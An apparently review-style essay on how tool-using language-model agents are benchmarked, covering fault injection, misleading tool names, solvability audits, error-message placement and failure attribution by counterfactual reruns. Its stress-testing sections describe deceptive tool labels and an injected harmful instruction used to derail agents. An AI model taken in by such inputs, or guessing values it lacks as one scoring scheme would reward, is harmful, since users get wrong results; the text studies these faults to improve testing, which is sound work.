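In *Towards Reliable Benchmarking*, Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025) also used tools with hidden workings, but scored only the final value. Their program, FuncBenchGen, generates a new network of tools for each task, with names such as `func_yep`, so no model can have seen the task in training. The model gets some starting values and has to find a target value. It must infer from the input and output types which tools' outputs serve as inputs to which other tools. A tool that receives a wrong input returns a random number without an error message.

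The model may make up to twice as many calls as the task needs, which leaves room to backtrack. GPT-5 solved 72.5% of the tasks that needed 5 tools, 38.2% of those that needed 10, and 15.0% of those that needed 20. Its successful runs on the longest tasks averaged 22 calls. The extra calls may have been repairs or unnecessary steps, but a strict comparison with a 20-call path would have lowered the scores of those runs either way.

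The seven models almost never called a nonexistent tool or gave the wrong number of inputs. Between 67% and 81% of their faulty calls used a value that the model had not yet obtained, typically because it had skipped the call that supplies it. Another 18% to 33% used an incorrect value, such as one from an irrelevant tool. Calls made too early were more common than calls that carried forward stale values, the error that Maekawa and colleagues emphasize.

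These shares are based on individual calls, and one early mistake can probably produce several faulty calls. The labels may mix new errors with errors caused by earlier ones, even though the final score doesn't. The number of faulty calls also depends on how long a model keeps making calls. Gemini 2.5 Flash made only 235 faulty calls, compared with 6,054 for GPT-5, because it stopped after about one call in most of its failed runs.

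An experiment by Maekawa and colleagues gives better evidence about the cause. They changed the tools so that each result also listed every value obtained so far, including the wrong ones. The list added no new information, but GPT-5's success rate on tasks with five required tools rose from 62.5% to 81.3%. Two of the other models improved little or got slightly worse. Without the list, GPT-5 evidently failed many runs because it lost track of values it had already obtained. A score that gives no credit for anything after the first mismatch would be poor at detecting this, because it can't distinguish a model that lost a value from one that never had the chance to get it.

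### Which measures the objection affects

The objection is strongest against scores that compare every call with its counterpart on a reference path and then average the matches. The exact-match score in *TRAJECT-Bench* (2025) compares the whole run with the reference and gives one result, so it doesn't count later mismatches separately, but it still can't credit a repair. If the task has only one valid path, the position of the first mismatch is unaffected, because the distortion begins after it.

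Noorain and colleagues also list τ-bench and BFCL among the benchmarks that score against a fixed reference. This is misleading for τ-bench, because an agent that repairs its mistake and reaches the expected end state can still get full credit.

According to *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026), the checker for the multi-turn part of BFCL compares the state after each of the user's turns and requires every result from the reference calls to appear somewhere among the model's results. It ignores order and extra calls. *Switchcraft* (2026) points out that a model can therefore get credit for repairing a mistake within the same turn, but not in a later one. A model can also leave everything in the right state and still fail the turn because it found the same facts through a different lookup. In the basic category, 532 of the 1,142 reference calls only read information.

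Other scoring rules leave more room for repairs. *M^3-Bench* (2025) matches calls to the reference wherever they occur in the run, so a wrong call followed by the right one can still earn credit. The expert labels in Fan and colleagues' benchmark also allow for repairs. Checks of whether each call can run don't need a reference path.

Some tests avoid the problem by using only a corrected history. *CONFETTI* (2025) restores the correct conversation before each turn it scores. Like T-Eval, such tests can't measure how a model copes with its own mistakes. *TRACER* (Kher, DK and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that shows a model only the few tools most likely to come next, based on past successful runs. With a corrected history, GPT-5.4 chose the intended tool 61.9% of the time when shown 5 of the 128 tools, up from 57.2% when shown all of them.

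When GPT-5.4 continued from its own calls, the gain disappeared. Its task success was 58.3% with the program at its best setting and 58.2% without it, and at most settings the program lowered it slightly. An early wrong choice often led to a sequence that wasn't in the stored runs. The two measures differ, so the comparison isn't exact, and Kher and colleagues concede that their first measure counts valid alternative orders as wrong. Still, a developer who tested only with corrected histories would have expected an improvement that users would not have seen.

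Single-call tests such as ToolRobustBench, by Zheng and colleagues, largely avoid this objection because there is no later call for an error to affect. A smaller version of the problem remains within the call, because the right arguments depend on the tool. If the model chooses the wrong tool, for example, RoTBench's scores can't show whether it filled in the arguments sensibly for that tool.

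## Whether the disrupted tasks are fair tests

A tester can bring any model's success rate down to 0 by making the tasks impossible. If a tool result no longer includes the 9 km of the metro trip, and the model can't get the distance from anywhere else, its failure to report the distance is no sign of a weakness. Before counting a failure against a model, a tester should therefore check four conditions:

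- The task is still solvable, so the model can reach the expected answer from what it can see or do.
- The fault reaches the model, in a form the model can read.
- The fault is detectable, meaning that something available to the model contradicts a false result.
- The fault resembles faults that occur in deployed systems.

If a test breaks one of the first three conditions, the model may not be at fault for failing it. Failing a test that breaks only the last condition shows a real weakness, but users may never run into it.

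ToolBench-X keeps at least one path to the correct answer in every task, and AgentNoiseBench's disruptions also had to leave the tasks solvable. ToolRobustBench does not guarantee solvability, but its designers later audited the subtype on which models did worst.

### Missing evidence in ToolRobustBench

That subtype removes evidence from the tool result. Zheng and colleagues counted a case as solvable if at least one of their seven models had solved it. They also asked a human annotator to judge, for 60 altered tool results, whether the original answer was fully recoverable, partly recoverable or lost.

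| Severity | Solved by at least one model | At least partly recoverable, according to the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 23 of 48 | 20 of 20 |
| Medium | 25 of 48 | 14 of 20 |
| Heavy | 1 of 48 | 7 of 20 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that systematically unrecoverable tasks don't explain the failures, because the annotator could recover at least part of the answer in 68.3% of the cases, while the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded in only 27.8%.

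This reply works fairly well for the light cases, but not for the heavy ones. The annotator judged that 13 of the 20 heavy cases could not be even partly recovered. With so few cases, the true share that is at least partly recoverable could be anywhere from about 18% to 57%, but even at 57%, many cases would require something the model can't know. The comparison of 68.3% with 27.8% also uses two standards, because a partly recoverable answer counts for the annotator, but a model has to return the whole expected result.

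Both checks can also make the tasks look harder than they are. All seven models may fail a solvable task, and the number of solved cases depends on which models took part. Of the 49 cases that at least one model solved, 21 were solved by Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone, so without it the count would have been 28. The annotator saw only the altered tool result, whereas the models also had the user's request. For example, if the tester deletes the metro trip's origin from the record, a model can restore "hotel" from the request, though it can't restore a deleted distance that way.

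The scoring makes the problem worse. The expected answer stays the same even when the evidence for it is missing, so a model that reports that the result contains no distance scores 0, the same as a model that makes up 12 km. Training a model on this score would encourage it to guess, because only a guess can match the expected answer. In the benchmark's disrupted environment, the expected response does change, and a model can get credit for recognizing that a call only partly succeeded. Zheng and colleagues could do the same for missing evidence by making "the distance is missing" the expected answer in the unrecoverable cases.

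### What the unsolvable cases do to the results

Removing evidence accounts for about 865 of the benchmark's 4,306 failures under perturbation, or one in five. Even without evidence removal, the models would still do worst on altered tool results, with an average success rate of about 0.56.

The heavy level is a harder test of that conclusion because it contains most of the doubtful cases. Without the removal of evidence, average success with heavily altered tool results would be about 0.28, compared with 0.49 for heavily altered requests and 0.51 for heavy disruptions of the environment. Models also averaged only about 0.42 on the 49 cases that at least one of them had solved, and selecting cases this way inflates the average.

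So the unsolvable cases exaggerate how badly models read altered results, but they don't create the finding.

A broader audit found some ambiguity in the other subtypes too. Annotators reviewed 140 runs, ten from each of the 14 subtypes. Zheng and colleagues set aside the unclear judgments, which left only 86 verdicts on task success to compare with the scorer's. Of those, 89.5% agreed. The sample deliberately included many heavy and failed cases, so unclear cases are probably less common in the benchmark as a whole.

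### The same error in a different place

A fault that never reaches the model can't test it. In Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, more than a quarter of the runs meant to return partial results contained no change, because the tool had nothing to cut. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) counts a run only if the fault took effect and the agent received the false result. Of its 1,191 runs, 1,189 met both conditions.

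Even an error message that arrives intact can have very different effects depending on where it appears in the conversation. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested this on 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Clients normally leave an error in the tool result. Woo and colleagues compared this with a note that restates the failed call and its error and adds a sentence of guidance, such as telling the model to inform the user because no retry can help. They varied where the note appeared and whether the failed call and its result stayed in the conversation.

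The clearest case is Llama-3.3-70B after an error that it can't fix, such as a refusal for lack of permission. The right response is to stop calling tools and tell the user:

| What the model receives | Share of cases in which it stops |
|---|---|
| The error in the tool result, with no note | 95% |
| The note at the end of the user's earlier message, with the failed call removed | 2% |
| The same note in a new user message, with the failed call kept | 100% |

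The last two rows use the same note template and guidance, yet the model almost never stops in one and always stops in the other. With the note in the earlier message, the smaller Llama-3.1-8B stopped in 0 of 60 cases, even when the guidance was strengthened to "Do not call any tool again." Adding a new user message after the failed call raised this to 59 of 60.

This contrast appears mostly in the two Llama models. Without them, the average difference between the two forms of the note was at most 0.2 points. Taking the error out of the tool result affected more models. When a temporary error stayed there, five of six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. When Woo and colleagues moved it into a note, the same five almost always responded correctly. Besides changing the error's position, though, the note describes the failed call in new words and replaces the original exchange.

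Woo and colleagues then built the new-message form into the software that runs the models and tested it on ToolMaze, the benchmark with faults at fixed points. Success with explicit faults rose by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. Qwen3-8B's success with explicit transient faults rose from 3% to 43%. The same change made no measurable difference on Loud/Quiet, a set of 24 longer tasks with both visible and silent failures.

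The ToolMaze gains include the effects of both the guidance and its placement. Good guidance may help more than these gains suggest, because the software identified the error type and gave the right advice for only 29.8% of the explicit errors. A client given the exact fault that the tester had injected did another 17 to 19 points better, although it left its guidance in the tool result.

A recovery rate depends on the message format as well as the model. Two benchmarks could inject the same timeout and report different recovery rates for the same model only because they display the error in different places. A format may also suit one model family better than another, so using the same format for every model doesn't guarantee a fair ranking.

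The software that runs the model can affect results just as much. On ToolMaze tasks without faults, Llama-3.3-70B succeeded in 82% of runs with Woo and colleagues' software and in 24% with llama.cpp, a widely used alternative. It would be wrong to attribute that gap to the model or to its handling of faults. Testers should publish the exact messages the model receives and try at least two ways of delivering them.

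Woo and colleagues claim only that delivery is a separate factor in recovery, and they don't recommend one form for every model. They tested models from three open families, set to always output the most likely next word, so the size of the effect in current closed models is unknown.

### A negative stock count and a plausible price

An implicit fault produces no error message, so the model has to notice it. If a shop's inventory tool reports −4 units in stock, the record itself gives the model reason for doubt, because stock can't be negative. But if a tool returns a price of $39 when the true price is $49, nothing about $39 looks wrong. The model can discover the error only from another source, such as the product's own record or an earlier result. If there is no such source, accepting the price isn't a mistake.

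A benchmark that mixes the two kinds of fault will report a single rate of missed faults, which combines misses from careless reading, misses from a failure to check, and unavoidable misses. ToolMaze's low recovery rates for implicit faults are therefore hard to interpret unless we know that a model could have caught each false value.

He and colleagues set out what a tester has to show before claiming that an agent relied on a false result despite evidence against it. They call such evidence counterevidence, and it has to meet five requirements:

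- It comes from a source at least as authoritative as the false result.
- It concerns the same item, such as the same booking.
- It concerns the same state or request. A booking record from before a change can't show whether the change went through.
- The tester's intervention hasn't altered it to agree with the false result.
- Together with what the agent already knows about the task and the tools, it is enough to contradict the false result.

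The tester also has to show that the agent could have seen this evidence in time. For every case, He and colleagues recorded a sequence of permitted calls that completes the evidence at step $T_E$, before the agent first uses the affected fact at step $T_S$ ($T_E < T_S$). The agent may make different calls, so they measure both times again in each real run, where the evidence can arrive before the first use, after it, or never.

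They built 120 such cases from the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench and tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A model attempted a case with a fault only if it had already solved the same task without one. The main results cover one run per model and case:

| Fault | Evidence against it | Runs that relied on the false information |
|---|---|---|
| Return flight moved to an earlier date | The outbound flight, in the same record | 149 of 149 |
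| Type of payment changed | The payment identifier, in the same record | 89 of 150 |
| Option of an ordered item changed | The product record, once matched to the item | 47 of 58 |
| Booking change suppressed, but reported as successful | A fresh look at the booking | 101 of 141 |

Like the negative stock count, the false date was impossible, because it put a round trip's return before its departure. The agent had received both dates in the same record, yet every run used the false date. These failures clearly count against the models.

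In the last row, the agent relied on the false report of success in 101 runs. It had seen the unchanged booking beforehand in only 17 of them, saw it afterwards in 27, and never saw it in the other 57. Only the first 17 runs support the claim that agents ignore contrary evidence, so the row does not show that they do so 72% of the time.

The other 84 runs are still informative, because the agents could have checked the booking. It is debatable whether they should have. Rereading every record after a successful update adds many unnecessary calls, although it may be worthwhile for a flight. GPT-5.6 Luna checked the booking before relying on the report in all 29 of its runs and accepted the false report only once, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro never checked in 30 runs and accepted it every time.

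Small features of the interface also affected whether agents checked. When He and colleagues removed a cue to reread the booking, the number of runs in which agents reread it fell from 61 to 18 of 115, and the number in which they accepted the false report rose from 76 to all 115. The timing of the evidence relative to first use also varied between runs of the same model on the same case, in 11 of 89 groups of repeated runs. A tester therefore can't show that a fault is detectable in one run and assume that every run offered the same evidence.

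He and colleagues also made some faults undetectable by changing the authoritative record to match the false information. Agents accepted the suppressed booking change in all 56 runs, compared with 47 of 56 when the contradiction was available. For the changed item option, acceptance rose from 22 of 25 runs to all 25. Most runs failed in both conditions, so a tester can't tell from a high failure rate alone whether the fault was detectable.

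The rates come from four faults in two simulated businesses, and He and colleagues don't present them as estimates for agents in general. They also caution that runs with early and late evidence differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the evidence.

### Perturbations taken from bug reports

For the last condition, realism, AgentRobustBench makes the most explicit case. Zhou and colleagues linked each of its 22 perturbation types to bug reports on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults, or to published research. They applied the perturbations to 199 single-turn tasks from five older benchmarks and tested 21 models, nearly all of them open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Averaged over the models, success fell as follows:

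| What the tester changes | Types | Average drop, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the request or of the descriptions | 4 | 3 |
| Added tools that share the right tool's name or resemble it | 6 | 15 |
| Misleading names and descriptions, mostly about cost or speed | 6 | 41 |
| An error message in place of the first tool result | 6 | 29 |

In a typical misleading case, the user asks for a cheap option, and one tool has "Budget" in its name but lists a higher cost in its description. Models tended to rely on the name.

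These results seem to conflict with those of ToolRobustBench, where changes to the tool description did the least damage. But ToolRobustBench mostly replaces helpful names and phrases with uninformative ones, while AgentRobustBench adds labels that point to the wrong tool. They also test different models. A claim that a model copes well with altered tool descriptions therefore means little unless we know how they were altered.

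Zhou and colleagues reread every report they cite and replaced two that described something else. They say that 18 of the 22 types each have direct support from a single report and that support for the other four is looser. Several types share a report, so there are 14 reports in all, two of which concern other benchmarks rather than deployed products. A report shows that a fault happened but not how often, so Iannillo and colleagues' mix of faults is better evidence about frequency.

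The tests also differ from the reports behind them. The report behind the duplicate tool names describes a developer kit that froze, so the model may never have had a chance to choose between the tools. In the report on timeouts, the client had no time limit, whereas the benchmark gives the model a clear message that the call timed out. The report on malformed data describes a tool call that the software silently dropped. In all three, the software around the model failed, so the benchmark tests how a model would respond to a message that it might not have received in the original incident.

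Zhou and colleagues have good reasons for simplifying. Fixed error messages make the test repeatable, and a fault at the first call of every task means that all models face it from the same starting point. This makes the models easier to compare, but the results don't estimate how often they would fail in use.

It is also unclear whether some of the benchmark's tasks can be solved. Among the misleading labels, abbreviated names led to the largest drops in performance. In the published example, the user asks for a type of gene mutation, the list contains both `mutation_type.find` and `mut_type.find`, and the expected answer is the abbreviated one. The user states no preference about cost or speed. The tools' descriptions may show which one to choose, but the example doesn't include them.

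### When persistence earns the credit

After an error message, AgentRobustBench gives credit only if the model calls the correct tool again. This is sensible after a timeout, but one of the messages is HTTP 401, which indicates that the credentials are invalid or expired. Repeating the call with the same credentials would normally fail again, and Woo and colleagues treat the same code as an error after which the model should stop and tell the user. AgentRobustBench would give no credit to a model that did this, even though their study would count it as correct.

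This affects how to interpret the training remedy that Zhou and colleagues tested. They borrowed domain randomization from robotics, where engineers train a robot under many random variations so that real conditions are less likely to differ from anything it has encountered. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with an existing reinforcement-learning recipe, but replaced the recipe's 4,000 clean tasks with perturbed ones. The perturbed tasks included altered wording, added tools and misleading labels, but no error messages.

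Compared with the same training recipe on clean tasks, average accuracy under perturbation rose from 0.404 to 0.463, while accuracy on clean tasks barely changed. The drop from misleading labels shrank from 45 to 33 points. The drop from error messages also shrank, from 32 to 23 points, although the model had never seen such errors in training.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this transfer to greater persistence, and their counts support this explanation. Across 1,194 runs with error messages, the number in which the model stopped without making another call fell from 380 to about 240. The model thus gained by trying again more often, even though the number of runs with a wrong second call rose from 428 to about 462.

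In this benchmark, retrying is always right. In ToolMaze, some faults are permanent and leave no alternative, so a more persistent model could do worse. If a call took effect before the error, retrying could also send a message twice. Zhou and colleagues present the remedy as partial, and they suggest training with real error responses and a reward that takes retries into account. To test whether such training improves judgment or only persistence, the tasks would also need to include errors after which the model should stop.

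## Whether the first failed stage reveals the cause

ToolRobustBench's scorer traces each failure to the earliest stage at which a call departed from the intended one. Developers usually want to know which change would have prevented the failure, and the first failed stage doesn't always show this. For example, when the model calls `estimate_travel_time` instead of the renamed `calculate_route`, the first failed stage is the choice of tool. But correcting that choice prevents the failure only if the model then fills in the arguments and reads the record correctly. In a longer task, another change might also have prevented the failure, such as a reminder to check the answer for a missing distance.

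A label can correctly identify where a call first went wrong and still be a poor guide to repairs. To show that the labelled stage caused the failure, a tester has to correct that stage, leave everything before it unchanged, and check whether the run succeeds.

### The repair test in ToolRobustBench

Zheng and colleagues report a check of this kind. For 98 failed runs, they asked whether correcting the output at the stage of the primary error would lead to success. It would have done so in 71 of them (72.4%):

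| Errors in the run | Runs | Would recover |
|---|---|---|
| One error | 48 | 48 |
| A cascade from one source | 28 | 23 |
| Several independent errors | 22 | 0 |

They conclude that the labels identify the causes of failures and don't merely describe them. But they don't report rerunning any model, so they apparently corrected the recorded output and recalculated the score.

If so, the first and last rows follow almost by construction. A run succeeds when it passes every check, so a run that failed only one check has to succeed once the tester corrects that error, and a run that failed several independent checks still has to fail after one correction. These two rows contain 70 of the 98 runs and would look much the same whatever the model would really have done after a correction.

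The cascades are more informative. In the metro example, the wrong tool takes the same three arguments as the right one, so replacing the tool's name produces the intended call, which shows that the choice of tool was the only error. But when the wrong tool takes different arguments, nobody can tell from the record what arguments the model would have given the right one. The recovery rate of 82% is also imprecise because it comes from only 28 runs, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 64 to 92%.

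Recovery varied with the part that was perturbed, which further limits what the test shows. The published percentages imply recovery in 5 of 5 runs with altered tool descriptions, 17 of 21 with altered requests, 49 of 51 with altered tool results, and 0 of 21 with a disrupted environment. Zheng and colleagues attribute the zero to correcting only the model's first response, when these tasks also require a later judgement about the status of the call. The repair therefore missed the stage named in the label. About 600 of the benchmark's roughly 800 cascades came from disrupted environments, so the test provides no support for most of the benchmark's cascade labels.

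"Cascade" also seems to have a looser meaning in the test than in the cascade rate. The four kinds of perturbation occur in nearly the same proportions in the 98 runs as in all the benchmark's failures. At the published cascade rates, about four of these runs should be cascades from outside the environment, but at least 23 were. Zheng and colleagues may have included runs in which one mistake caused several failed checks, even when the observed error was already the primary one.

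### What the audits and boundary rates add

Only about 5% of all failures were boundary violations, meaning that nearly all failures fell where the testers expected them. This low rate adds little support for the labels, because the scorer is given the part of the call that the tester disturbed and never counts an allowed spillover for that part as a violation. A longer list of allowed spillovers would lower the boundary-violation rate and raise the cascade rate without any change in the models' behavior. For a stronger test, Zheng and colleagues could withhold the perturbation from the scorer and see how often its labels still identify the disturbed part.

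Human annotators who hadn't seen the scorer's labels provide more independent evidence. In the audit of 140 runs, they agreed with the scorer on the primary error in 81.4% of 86 usable cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.755. Agreement on the observed error was 83.7%, so tracing errors back reduced agreement only slightly. But the sample included successful runs, where it is easy to agree that nothing went wrong.

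In a second audit of 30 attribution cases that Zheng and colleagues had chosen for their ambiguity, average agreement fell to 74.2%. Agreement on boundary violations was 93.3%, but if violations were as rare in these cases as in the whole benchmark, an annotator could reach a similar figure by never reporting one.

These audits show that the labels are usually a reasonable reading of the record, but they can't establish that a repair would have worked. This is because an annotator reading a finished run has to guess what the model would have done after the repair, as the scorer's designers did.

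### Two attempts at repair

Zheng and colleagues also tried two repairs on GPT-5.4 Mini, with 30 tasks each. In tasks with altered tool descriptions, they printed a readable alias next to each altered name, and success rose from 21 tasks to all 30. In tasks with altered requests, they told the model to reason step by step about the arguments, and success stayed at 21. They think both results confirm that the failures began with the choice of tool.

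The first repair works because the alias restores the information that the perturbation removed. This shows that the altered names caused the nine failures, but not at which stage, because a clear name helps the model both understand the tool and choose it. The repair also gives little guidance on how to help a model when nobody can supply the alias.

The unchanged result for altered requests fits the diagnosis, but it would also be expected if the instruction never helped. Only nine tasks failed at the start. Even if the instruction repaired one failure in five on average, there would be a 13% chance ($0.8^9$) that it repaired none of the nine. Zheng and colleagues could make the result more convincing by testing the same instruction on failures labelled as wrong arguments, where it should help, and by testing the altered requests with an instruction about choosing tools.

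### Two perturbations at once

When two things go wrong, correcting the first failed stage may leave the second problem in place. Zheng and colleagues tested five pairs of perturbations on all seven models, with 16 tasks for each combination of model, pair and severity. Success was generally lower than under the more harmful perturbation alone, so they concluded that the perturbations often make each other worse.

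That comparison sets the bar too low, because two obstacles can do more damage than one without affecting each other. If 80% of runs get past one obstacle and 80% get past another, and the two are independent, only 64% get past both. An estimate for independent perturbations multiplies the two success rates and divides by the clean rate of 0.979, since each rate already includes the few failures that happen without any perturbation. At the medium level this gives

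$$\frac{0.621 \times 0.887}{0.979} \approx 0.56.$$

| Severity | More harmful one alone | Less harmful one alone | Both, if independent | Both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0.621 | 0.887 | 0.56 | 0.448 |
| Heavy | 0.292 | 0.722 | 0.215 | 0.200 |

At the heavy level, the measured rate is almost what independence would predict, so little interaction is needed to explain it. At the medium level, it is about 11 points lower than predicted, which suggests that some pairs interact. The predicted rates are rough because they are products of averages over all pairs and models. Multiplying the rates for each model and pair before averaging could give somewhat different figures.

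The largest losses came from two pairs that combined rival candidates in the tool result with either similar neighboring tools or a contradictory request. A model that can't determine what the user wants has less basis for rejecting the wrong record, so an interaction is plausible here. In two other pairs, at one severity each, success was 8 and 11 points higher than under the more harmful perturbation alone. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to floor effects or to feedback that made the problem more obvious. They also excluded pairs on which nearly every run failed, so the averages don't describe all possible combinations.

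### Finding the decisive step in longer runs

Finding the cause of a failure in a run of many steps, possibly by several agents, is called failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known benchmark for it, Who&When, which contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, a model has to name the agent responsible and the decisive step.

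Zhang and colleagues define the decisive step by a hypothetical correction. Let $Z(\tau) = 1$ mean that run $\tau$ fails, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the same run with agent $i$'s mistake at step $t$ corrected. The mistake is decisive if

$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0,$$

and if several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. The definition also adjusts all actions after step $t$ so that they are correct. Taken literally, this nearly always selects the first mistake, because an agent that makes no further mistakes will normally succeed. What the actual agent would have done after the correction is a different matter.

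Three experts read the logs and decided which step was decisive, without carrying out these corrections. The work took them about 84 hours in total. They were unsure about 15 to 30% of their own labels and settled those cases by discussion. The best methods in 2025 identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

Newer models identify the step more often, but still miss it most of the time. *DeFA* (2026) includes a baseline in which a model reads a Who&When log one step at a time until it finds a mistake. This baseline identified the exact step in 22 to 27% of the failures and came within three steps in about 60%. *ReCast* (2026) applied the same approach with Qwen3.5-27B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. Accuracy ranged from 11 to 32% on Who&When and TraceElephant, a later benchmark from *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026). Specialized methods may do better than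 these simple baselines.

Some of the misses may be defensible. In *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three annotators independently marked the earliest step in each failed run at which someone could usefully intervene. All three chose the same step in 74% of 536 failures. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) doesn't assume that a failure has a single decisive step, and has models list several steps that contributed to it, with a reason and a better action for each.

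Many failures may have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined 596 failed runs on τ-bench. They looked for a change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the expected result, and found one in only 66 runs (11%). In most of the others, the agent stopped too early. For these runs, they use the point where the agent stopped as the label, by convention.

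This convention makes high scores easy to get. Always picking the last step, without reading the run, matched the labels in 67 to 96% of cases. On the failures with a confirmed point of no return, the same rule did little better than chance. A method's accuracy therefore means little unless the tester also reports the accuracy of such a rule.

### Errors that testers put in themselves

Testers can avoid disputed labels by inserting an error at a known step. Who&When Pro, a much larger successor to Who&When, does this by giving an agent a harmful instruction at one step and then letting the run continue. However, the insertion can leave traces that reveal the error.

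Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found such traces in runs of two agent systems. A simple word-counting classifier scored each step separately, so it couldn't check a claim against earlier steps. It still found the inserted error in 100% of the runs from one system and 95% from the other. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 could read the whole run, but on the first system they found the error in 58.8%, 57.2% and 56.3% of runs, respectively.

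In 310 of the first system's 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the inserted error. Small models that Xu and Gao trained on the labels learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped, and scored almost 100%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, these models lost between 31 and 99 points, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had not been trained on the labels, lost at most 9.

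The ranking of methods can also reverse between inserted and natural errors. On AFTraj, a benchmark with 108 inserted errors and 55 natural ones, a classifier that saw only the current step found 66% of the inserted errors, while GPT-4.1 found 48%. On the natural errors, the classifier found 20% and GPT-4.1 found 55%. All the coding failures were inserted, so differences in subject may explain part of the reversal.

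ToolRobustBench has less of this problem, because the model makes its own mistake after the disturbance. But its testers still have to infer how the disturbance led to the failure.

### Rerunning from a repaired step

The most direct way to test a diagnosis is to restore the situation just before the suspected step, correct that step, and let the same agent continue. Luan and colleagues did this by feeding recorded responses back to the agents up to the chosen step and running everything after it live. One targeted correction repaired 20.15% of the 536 failures, while restarting without guidance repaired at most 6.90%, even with three attempts.

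A successful rerun can still be luck, because an agent may do better the second time without any correction. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, control for this. A model reads a failed run in a simulated shop's back office and proposes one replacement action $a'$ for the agent's original action $a_t$ at step $t$. The original agent then continues five times after each of the two actions. With $Y_j = 1$ for a successful continuation, the score is

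$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a_t).$$

When Canale and Soulis restarted the agent at a random step with its original action, it succeeded in 27.7% of continuations, compared with only 3.5% when they restarted it at the first irreversible action. The chance of a lucky recovery depends on where the rerun begins, so the control has to start at the same step as the repair.

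On 62 failures that recurred in repeated attempts, the best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the agent's success by 51.3 points (95% confidence interval 40 to 63). GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both raised it by 42.9. No difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. There were five failures that no model could repair with a single action, perhaps because they combined several mistakes. Two thirds of the failures came from one small model, so the figures may not apply to stronger agents.

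A successful repair doesn't identify a unique cause either. In one run, the agent failed because its email to a customer was missing or incomplete. DeepSeek V4 Pro proposed a better email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four of five attempts instead of one. Claude Fable 5.1 proposed looking up an order at step 34, and the agent then succeeded in three of five attempts instead of none. Both repairs raised the success rate by 60 percentage points, although they came nine steps apart. Under a benchmark with one correct label per run, at least one of them would have counted as wrong.

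Canale and Soulis accept this and describe their score as a measure of effective intervention rather than of root causes. That is probably more useful to a developer who wants the agent to succeed. Agreement with other models about the decisive step was a weak guide to effective intervention. GPT-6 Astra agreed most often with the other models' choice of step but ranked only eighth by the repairs it achieved.

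When several steps jointly affect a result, correcting only one can understate the importance of each. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) addresses this with Shapley values, a game-theory technique for dividing credit for a joint result among its contributors. It reruns the agent with different combinations of steps replaced and averages how much each step contributes. So far, the replay method has been checked only on artificial examples with known causes.

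Restoring the earlier situation is also hard. If an agent has sent a wrong refund, correcting the transcript doesn't return the money. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) report in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that even an exact copy of the stored state can behave differently. They restored 24 saved states of a test environment whose tools failed at random. At a failure rate of 5%, 9 of the restored runs diverged from the original, and at 20%, 20 did. The copies didn't include the position of the random-number generator, so the tools failed at different moments. When they restored that too, all 24 runs matched.

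Copies that started from the same random seed agreed every time, so comparing only those copies would have hidden the problem. The final scores never changed in this experiment, which used a fixed program in place of a language model. It is unknown how much such differences would change a model's behavior. Testers who inject faults at fixed points, as in ToolMaze, avoid this source of error.

For ToolRobustBench, the decisive experiment would take fairly little compute, because each run contains only one call. When the scorer attributes a failure to the choice of tool, the tester would supply the right tool and have the same model write the arguments and the answer several times. One control would restart the model at the same point without the correction. Another would supply the right arguments and leave the choice of tool to the model. If the scorer's label identifies the cause, supplying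 the tool should make clearly more runs succeed than either control does. For the environment, the tester would have to correct one of the four judgements, such as the status of the call, and check whether the model then gets the other three right.
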